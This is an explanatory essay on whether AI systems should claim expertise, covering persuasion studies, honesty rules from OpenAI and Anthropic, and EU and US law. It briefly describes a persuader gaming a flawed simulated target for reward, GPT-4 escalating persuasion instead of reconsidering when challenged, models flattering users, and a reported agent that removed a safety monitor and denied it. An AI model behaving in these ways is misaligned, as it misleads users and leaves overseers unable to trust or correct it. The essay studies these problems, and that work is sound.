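
In one matched pair of conversations about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the plain language model by 0.3 points out of 100, while the repeated sentence moved it by 89. A persuader trained on such a target could earn a high reward without learning to argue. Moore and colleagues warn that a simulator that doesn't behave like people can favour the wrong strategies.

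The naive program never claimed to be an expert, so this is evidence about unsupported statements. A target that accepts them might also accept an unsupported credential, but that needs testing.

Moore and colleagues didn't try the naive program on people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a close equivalent. The participants were students who had answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability correctly and very confidently. Some then talked to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, which argued for the wrong answer. Others only read a line stating that, according to an AI assistant, the wrong answer was correct. The conversations changed 42% of answers and the one-line assertion changed 17%. People gave some weight to the assertion but, unlike the two language-model targets, responded much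 more to an argument.

The Bayesian target looks safer for training, but the evidence that it resembles people is limited. GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian target's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the plain language model's, but these ratings come from a single language model. The two simulators were almost equally accurate in matching the beliefs of real people who had started from similar beliefs, with average errors of 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for the plain model.

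The Bayesian target's design could also encourage boasting. Each copy has one of three personas, which give weight only to reasoning, only to emotion or only to the speaker's credibility, so a model training against the third could learn that boasting works. No persona becomes harder to persuade when a speaker claims credibility, although such claims were associated with less persuasion among the study's human participants.

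Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers and assign rewards. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues found that adding invented references to an answer could make such judges favour it. A judge like that would reward the appearance of cited authority, whether or not the sources existed. Human judges might not correct the problem, because people rarely check an AI's citations.

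### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

Existing models give some idea of which ways of persuading ordinary training has already taught. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations between users and five language models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit about marketing, mental health, politics and general knowledge. Another language model then labelled the persuasion techniques in each reply, using a list of 40.

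Models wrote 7,657 replies without any instruction to persuade, and all but three of the replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3%. None of the six most common techniques was an appeal to experts or to the speaker's authority. In mental health conversations, the models relied more on encouragement, which appeared in 53.1% of replies.

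Almost any explanation contains a logical appeal, even a sensible answer about allergies, so these figures don't mean that chatbots are constantly trying to change people's minds. The figures may also undercount authority claims, because the labelling model could list at most three techniques per reply. A passing "in my expert opinion" could be left out when the same reply also contained reasoning, statistics and encouragement.

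Human replies on the same topics used logical appeals much less often, in 22.6% of cases, and relied more on negative emotions and the experiences of non-experts. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the models mostly did more of what they already did. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies, and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Questions encouraging the user to reflect fell to 3.7%, so the models gave people less help in thinking for themselves.

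Among the five models, Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence than average, while Qwen3 used more emotional support. All five answered the same questions, so the differences probably come from how each developer trained its model. It is therefore risky to use one company's system to predict what AI in general will learn.

The simulated users were rarely in a position to challenge an answer that mattered for their work, as a worried professional would. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 for business analysis. When the consultants questioned its work, GPT-4 tended to argue harder instead of reconsidering, combining appeals to its credibility with logic and emotion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it also flooded them with data and analysis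 they hadn't requested. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that GPT-4's design involves "escalating persuasion when challenged".

Downes doubts that the business task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model may have been reasonable to defend its analysis. He also points out that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4. To show that the model was resisting correction, researchers would need to give it tasks with known answers and compare how it responded to challenges when it was right and when it was wrong.

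The pattern still matters for training because it suggests that doubt can prompt appeals to credibility. Jones and colleagues likewise found that language models appealed to authority more often when arguing against a participant's initial answer than when supporting it. A reward model trained on such conversations could therefore give authority claims lower scores just because stubborn people hear more of them. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built in 2025 took the preceding conversation as input, which should reduce this error but can't remove it, since people don't express all their doubts.

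### Would users punish unearned authority?

A model that exaggerates its expertise might lose influence once users see its mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an assistant's record. In most of their experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. On the first four, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't.

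| Student's initial confidence on the fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low | No | 90% | 89% |
| High | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students showed no sign of following the assistant's advice less after four consecutive wrong answers. The wrong assistant's 10-point advantage in the last row could easily be chance. In the low-confidence experiment, students without feedback followed the wrong assistant's advice even though they suspected it made more mistakes, rating their frequency at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the accurate one.

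Feedback made a large difference, but an assistant that students had just seen fail four times still persuaded 61% of those who weren't confident in their own answer. Students seemed to trust the assistant from the start and lose trust as they saw it make mistakes.

In another experiment, where everyone got feedback, an AI's record mattered more than a person's. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the last question after answering every earlier question correctly, and 55% after getting half of them wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Seeing an AI make errors may therefore make people much less likely to be persuaded by it. But people often ask chatbots about things they can't easily check, and a resident who takes bad advice about a roundabout may not see any crash figures for years.

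None of these experiments varied whether the assistant claimed to be an expert. Jones and colleagues did find appeals to authority in 6% of conversations. On its own, the tactic was associated with 44% lower odds of persuading someone who disagreed, which would reduce a 70% chance to about 57%. The link was no longer significant after they controlled for other tactics and the participant's resistance. Their category also includes authority used as part of an argument's content, so the result may reflect citing authorities more than self-praise.

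Flattery was more consistently associated with success. When the model's first message flattered the participant, the odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened. This was still a correlation, but rewarding models for persuasion might well encourage flattery. Yet GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so training for other goals can evidently reduce a tactic that seems to persuade.

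### A model that knows when to boast

Even if authority claims backfire on average, a capable model might learn which listeners respond to them. Suppose 15% of residents move 16 points when the chatbot says it is an expert, and the rest move 2. The average is still about 4 points, as before. Everyone moves 10 points when the chatbot cites the crash figures.

A chatbot that always gave the figures would move residents 10 points on average. One that perfectly identified the receptive 15%, and boasted only to them, would average 10.9. Compared with giving the figures, boasting would gain 6 points with each receptive resident and lose 8 with each of the others, so it would raise the average only if at least 57% of the residents who heard it were receptive.

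The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that current models gain little from this kind of targeting. Some models received details about the listener, including age, politics, trust in AI and reasons for their opinion. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. The researchers also trained reward models on these details, so the small gains weren't just due to a lack of instructions.

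But a small average gain doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people. In the roundabout example, perfect targeting adds only 0.9 points overall, even though the receptive residents move 60% further than they would with evidence. The experiments also gave the AI only one short conversation. An assistant that remembers a user for months could try a claim of expertise on a minor question and see whether it worked.

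Some people's responses to a claim of authority are fairly predictable. The Missouri students who had little at stake gave much more weight to an expert label than those the proposed exam would affect. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on that trait. A model could infer from someone's writing whether they are interested in a subject and enjoy argument. If it then claimed authority more often with some users than with others, its developer would miss this by looking only at average persuasion, and would have to compare how often the model claims authority with different users.

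## What should an honest AI say about its own expertise?

A chatbot's honesty about its expertise depends on whether its words lead people to believe something true about that expertise. This is separate from whether it persuades them, since people can be persuaded by a lie or unconvinced by the truth.

### Five answers to one medical question

Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks an online pharmacy's chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make lisinopril less effective, and taking the two together can harm the kidneys. Many people take a short course without trouble, but the risk is higher for those who are older, have kidney disease or also take a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water). The chatbot has no information about which of these apply to the customer.

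| Case | Honest version | Dishonest version |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | "I'm an AI and don't have a pharmacist's licence." | "As a pharmacist, I can tell you that's fine." |
| True statement of competence | "I've done well in tests on drug interactions, but I can't see your kidney results." | "I've done well in tests on drug interactions, so you don't need to ask anyone else." |
| Confident tone | "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril. I can't tell how much it would affect you." | "A few days of ibuprofen definitely won't harm you." |
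| Silence about being an AI | The chatbot doesn't mention it, but the window is headed "AI assistant" | The chatbot goes by "Sam", and the window is headed "Ask our pharmacists" |
| Silence about a persuasive aim | The chatbot promotes the pharmacy's heat patches in a window headed "Our offers" | The chatbot promotes the same patches in a window headed "Independent advice" |

A chatbot that says "As a pharmacist" is lying, meaning it says something it knows is false and wants the listener to believe. Deception is broader, because a speaker can create a false belief without saying anything false. Both answers in the second row cite the same true test results, but the dishonest one uses them to suggest that the chatbot can judge this customer's case without their medical history.

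In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true sentence can imply something false. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes saying enough, staying relevant and having evidence for what they say. A customer who hears about test results therefore assumes they settle the question. Similarly, a speaker who flatly calls ibuprofen harmless implies they have good reason to be sure.

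Researchers can measure how much a chatbot's confident tone overstates its reliability. Suppose customers take "definitely" to mean that the chatbot is right 95% of the time, but an audit finds that only 160 of the 200 answers containing the word (80%) were correct. Customers then overestimate the reliability of these answers by 15 percentage points. The developer could fix this by training the chatbot to use "definitely" only for the kinds of question it nearly always gets right.

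Staying silent is deceptive when it leaves people with a false belief that the speaker could easily have prevented. Nearly everyone in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognised the AI without a label, so omitting the label misled few people. But the chatbot was also instructed to hide its persuasive goal, and revealing those instructions roughly halved its effect. Without the warning, many participants had probably treated it more like a neutral adviser than an advocate.

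Philosophers usually say that deception requires intent, and they disagree about whether a chatbot can have intentions. That disagreement rarely matters here, because the people at the pharmacy who chose the heading "Ask our pharmacists" can have them. Training could also make a model overclaim without anyone intending it. A developer that discovers this and doesn't correct it is responsible for the false impression.

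### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Its definition of deception includes false impressions created through selective emphasis, misleading implication or technically true statements. That covers both the false credential and the dishonest use of test results. The case of "Sam" is less clear, because Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

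The constitution also allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. A true and relevant statement of competence counts as evidence, so Claude may make one. But if a model picked out people who defer to experts without thinking and boasted only to them, it would be exploiting a bias even if the boast were true.

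Claude doesn't have to mention everything it knows. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes a passage on comforting a grieving person, which lets Claude choose what to emphasise as long as it avoids deception. Claude could likewise answer the ibuprofen question without listing its test scores.

OpenAI's rules have given businesses more room than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public guide to model behaviour, told models not to lie by default, and counted withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth as lying. Models also had to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence and capabilities. But a business could override this with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company tells its bot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred claims not to be sure. OpenAI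 classed that as correct behaviour, but warned that businesses that mislead people may violate its usage policies. Anthropic lets Claude decline to name the model behind a product, but doesn't let it deny being Claude.

On medical questions, the 2025 edition told models to give information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. If a user felt dizzy on standing up, a good answer would explain that the typical cause is a sudden drop in blood pressure and say when to see a doctor. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension," the medical name for that drop, was a violation. The diagnosis might well be right, but the model would be claiming more certainty than one symptom can support.

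OpenAI's revised Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Claiming expertise it lacks would clearly violate this value. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side.

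In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the revision similar to the previous version in both philosophy and practice. Explicit instructions can still override many of the principles. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For claims of expertise, an example showing that a model shouldn't pose as a pharmacist would therefore help less than one showing how much confidence a good test record justifies when the patient's history is missing.

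Models also break the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that a week earlier, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An older audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's, but the rules differed, so the scores don't show which model was more honest. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice, where false authority could do harm.

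### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The pharmacy's "Sam" would need a label because the heading suggests a human. A chatbot as recognisable as the one in the British experiment might be exempt.

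Article 50(1) doesn't require a chatbot to reveal its purpose or justify its claims of competence. Another part of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans purposefully deceptive or manipulative techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Deliberately false advice that damaged a customer's kidneys might meet that standard, but claiming expertise on roundabouts almost certainly wouldn't. Older EU consumer law also bars businesses from misleading customers about their qualifications.

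EU Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, comes closer to requiring disclosure of a persuasive aim. It has applied in full since October 2025. Political adverts must be labelled as political and name their sponsor. If a campaign uses personal data to target people, it must also explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but suggest that lawmakers borrow its approach. To match the disclosure that worked in the experiment, lawmakers would have to require disclosure of a chatbot's position and instructions as well as its sponsor.

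Several American states restrict AI systems that imply a clinical licence. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's bans on falsely claiming a healthcare licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers titles and phrases in a system's advertising and replies, and prohibits any suggestion that a licensed human is providing the care. An AI reply that used the phrase "As a pharmacist" would break this law, and naming a chatbot "Dr. Ebony", as in the breast-screening experiment, might too. A Nevada law from 2025 bars companies from representing that their AI can provide professional mental or behavioural healthcare. Illinois went further that year and prohibited AI systems from providing therapy, however they are described.

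A ban on falsely claiming a licence is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator can check who has one. Such a ban may not cover a chatbot that says "I know more about drug interactions than most doctors", because that statement doesn't claim a licence and might even be true.

### Does backfire make honesty cheap?

If false claims of authority make an AI less persuasive, and its developers want it to be persuasive (or its training rewards persuasiveness), then the developers might lose nothing by making it honest about its expertise.

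The evidence for the first premise is weak. Moore and colleagues found only a borderline correlation between credibility talk and less persuasion, and expert titles have mostly made little difference or helped slightly. Some false identities may work well. In the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, people changed their beliefs by about 6 points more when they thought the chatbot was human. A pharmacy could also call its chatbot a "senior medicines adviser" so that the chatbot wouldn't need to boast.

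Whether a lie pays also depends on how many people see through it. Suppose that a false credential adds 3 points of persuasion among customers who believe it and costs 9 points among those who don't. If the share who see through it is d, the average effect is

3 × (1 − d) − 9 × d = 3 − 12d

| Customers who see through the lie | Average effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 58% | −4.0 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | +1.8 |

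A developer who measured the 4-point backfire in the first row could bring the effect back to zero by making the chatbot honest. But making the lie more convincing, so that only 10% saw through it, would raise the effect further. Backfire therefore discourages only clumsy lies. People aren't very good at catching false statements from an AI. Listeners in the debates run by Hackenburg and colleagues barely noticed which persuaders were less accurate, and the students tested by Jones and colleagues kept following a consistently wrong assistant when nobody told them the answers.

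The second premise is only partly true. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI said an assistant's goal was "to assist humanity, not to shape it". But it permitted most persuasion when users asked for it, and it let businesses give a chatbot a fixed viewpoint that users might not know about. So the people who want persuasion will often be campaigners and sellers using someone else's model. They may also want more than to change beliefs. A pharmacy, for example, could profit from giving its chatbot a medical title if the title makes customers more likely to sign up or come back, even if it makes the advice no more convincing.

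Even if both premises were true, developers might only replace one kind of dishonesty with another. Selecting replies for persuasiveness has already made models' factual claims less accurate. A chatbot that can't call itself a pharmacist could still invent a trial in which 4,000 people took ibuprofen with lisinopril and nobody came to harm. That would probably mislead the customer more than the false title, because invented figures are harder to recognise as salesmanship. Developers would lose little by banning false titles that don't persuade anyone, but banning invented evidence that works would make their chatbots less persuasive.

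If an AI's self-praise backfires, a company loses little by banning false self-praise, and its competitors gain little by allowing it, so companies should be fairly willing to adopt such a rule. But they may resist a rule on factual accuracy, which matters more.

### When honesty has a price

Disclosing a persuasive aim can weaken messages that are true and useful. Suppose one campaign promotes a vaccine with accurate evidence and discloses its aim, while another spreads false rumours against the vaccine and hides its aim. If both got the results of the British experiment, the honest campaign would move people 6.3 points and the dishonest one 12.6, so voluntary disclosure would put the honest campaign at a disadvantage.

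A rule that applied to both campaigns would remove that disadvantage, but only if someone enforced it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because they otherwise depend on what the organisation behind the chatbot chooses to report. They also warn that a government or health agency could lose goodwill by using a persuasive chatbot openly, since people who saw the fuller disclosure judged the campaign more harshly. The effects may fade as people get used to such notices.

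Some of the drop in persuasion does the listener no harm. People are right to stop giving weight to an adviser's choice of side once they know the adviser was told which side to argue. But someone who then dismisses sound crash figures or vaccine trials is worse off. The British experiment measured support for policies, so it can't show how much of the drop was justified. A health agency could find out by also testing whether people who see the disclosure end up with more accurate beliefs about the vaccine.

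Disclosing the chatbot's aim and its evidence together might help, as in "The health department has asked me to encourage vaccination. Here are the trial results, including the side effects." People would then know to ignore which side the chatbot takes, but would still have a reason to take the results seriously. Nobody has yet compared such a message with the harsher warning in the British experiment.

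Even a well-meaning developer who expects people to be glad of the aim later has a reason not to hide it. In a passage of the revised OpenAI Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can point out consequences a person has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose as a choice they have made.

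An AI can also mislead people by understating what it knows. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions about drug interactions correctly but tells everyone, "I'm only an AI, so don't rely on me." Whether this warning helps people depends on where they look for answers instead.

| Where 1,000 customers get their answer | Share correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 95% | 50 |
| A pharmacist | 99% | 10 |
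| An online forum | 70% | 300 |

These figures are invented, but they show why a disclaimer isn't always the cautious choice. A disclaimer protects customers who can easily reach a pharmacist but harms those who turn to a forum instead.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recognised the problem. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave the example of a user who asks whether to buy a company's shares. The model violated the Spec if it replied that it wasn't a licensed adviser and then made generic remarks about goals and risk. The approved reply also declined to give direct advice, but it offered to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against buying. Anthropic's constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", or giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. It also says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

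An honest AI should distinguish between lacking a licence and lacking knowledge, and should name any missing fact that makes a professional worth asking. The pharmacy's chatbot could say, "I'm an AI and don't have a medical licence. I'm confident that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, but I don't know your kidney function, so please check with the pharmacist before you take it."

A model may still be wrong about its own abilities. Its training data includes many descriptions of older and weaker systems, which could lead it to understate its abilities, while a habit of sounding helpful could lead it to overstate them. Test results on similar questions are therefore better evidence than the model's own estimate. But an average score of 95% is weak evidence of how accurate the model will be for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.

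### Should honesty depend on what persuades people?

False credentials are objectionable even when they don't backfire, because the lies that work are the ones that leave people with false beliefs.

A rule that relied on backfire would also undermine itself. In the earlier Bayesian example, a bare claim of expertise lowered the probability that the speaker was an expert from 50% to 33%, because 60% of non-experts made such claims and only 30% of experts did. Suppose a strict honesty rule cut the share of non-experts who make them to 2%. The probability after hearing a claim would then be

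(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.16 ≈ 0.94

If a rule kept speakers honest about their expertise, people could believe those who claimed to be experts, which would help real experts and their listeners. But a liar would have far more to gain than when everyone was suspicious. The better the rule worked, the less listeners' distrust would help enforce it, and the more it would need audits and penalties.

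Anthropic bases its honesty rule on the argument that, as AIs become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about themselves and the world (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). That reason applies whether or not a particular lie would persuade anyone.

If patients know that a model sometimes lies for their own good, they have to doubt its true statements too, including its next warning about ibuprofen, because they can't tell which statements are lies. A model that talks to millions of people would spread that doubt widely, and it would sometimes be wrong about which lies do good. One could object that a false credential is still justified if it gets a frightened patient to take a life-saving drug, but judging the lie by its consequences means counting these harms as well.

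Persuasive effects matter more in deciding what to disclose, because nobody can disclose everything and each notice takes attention away from the others. Even then, how much a notice reduces persuasion is a poor measure of its success. AI labels barely affect persuasion, but a customer may still want to know whether a human is reading before describing an embarrassing symptom. A notice about a chatbot's aims could halve persuasion by making people think more carefully or by making them ignore good evidence. Regulators choosing between two versions of such a notice should test which one leaves people better at telling the chatbot's sound claims from its unsound ones.
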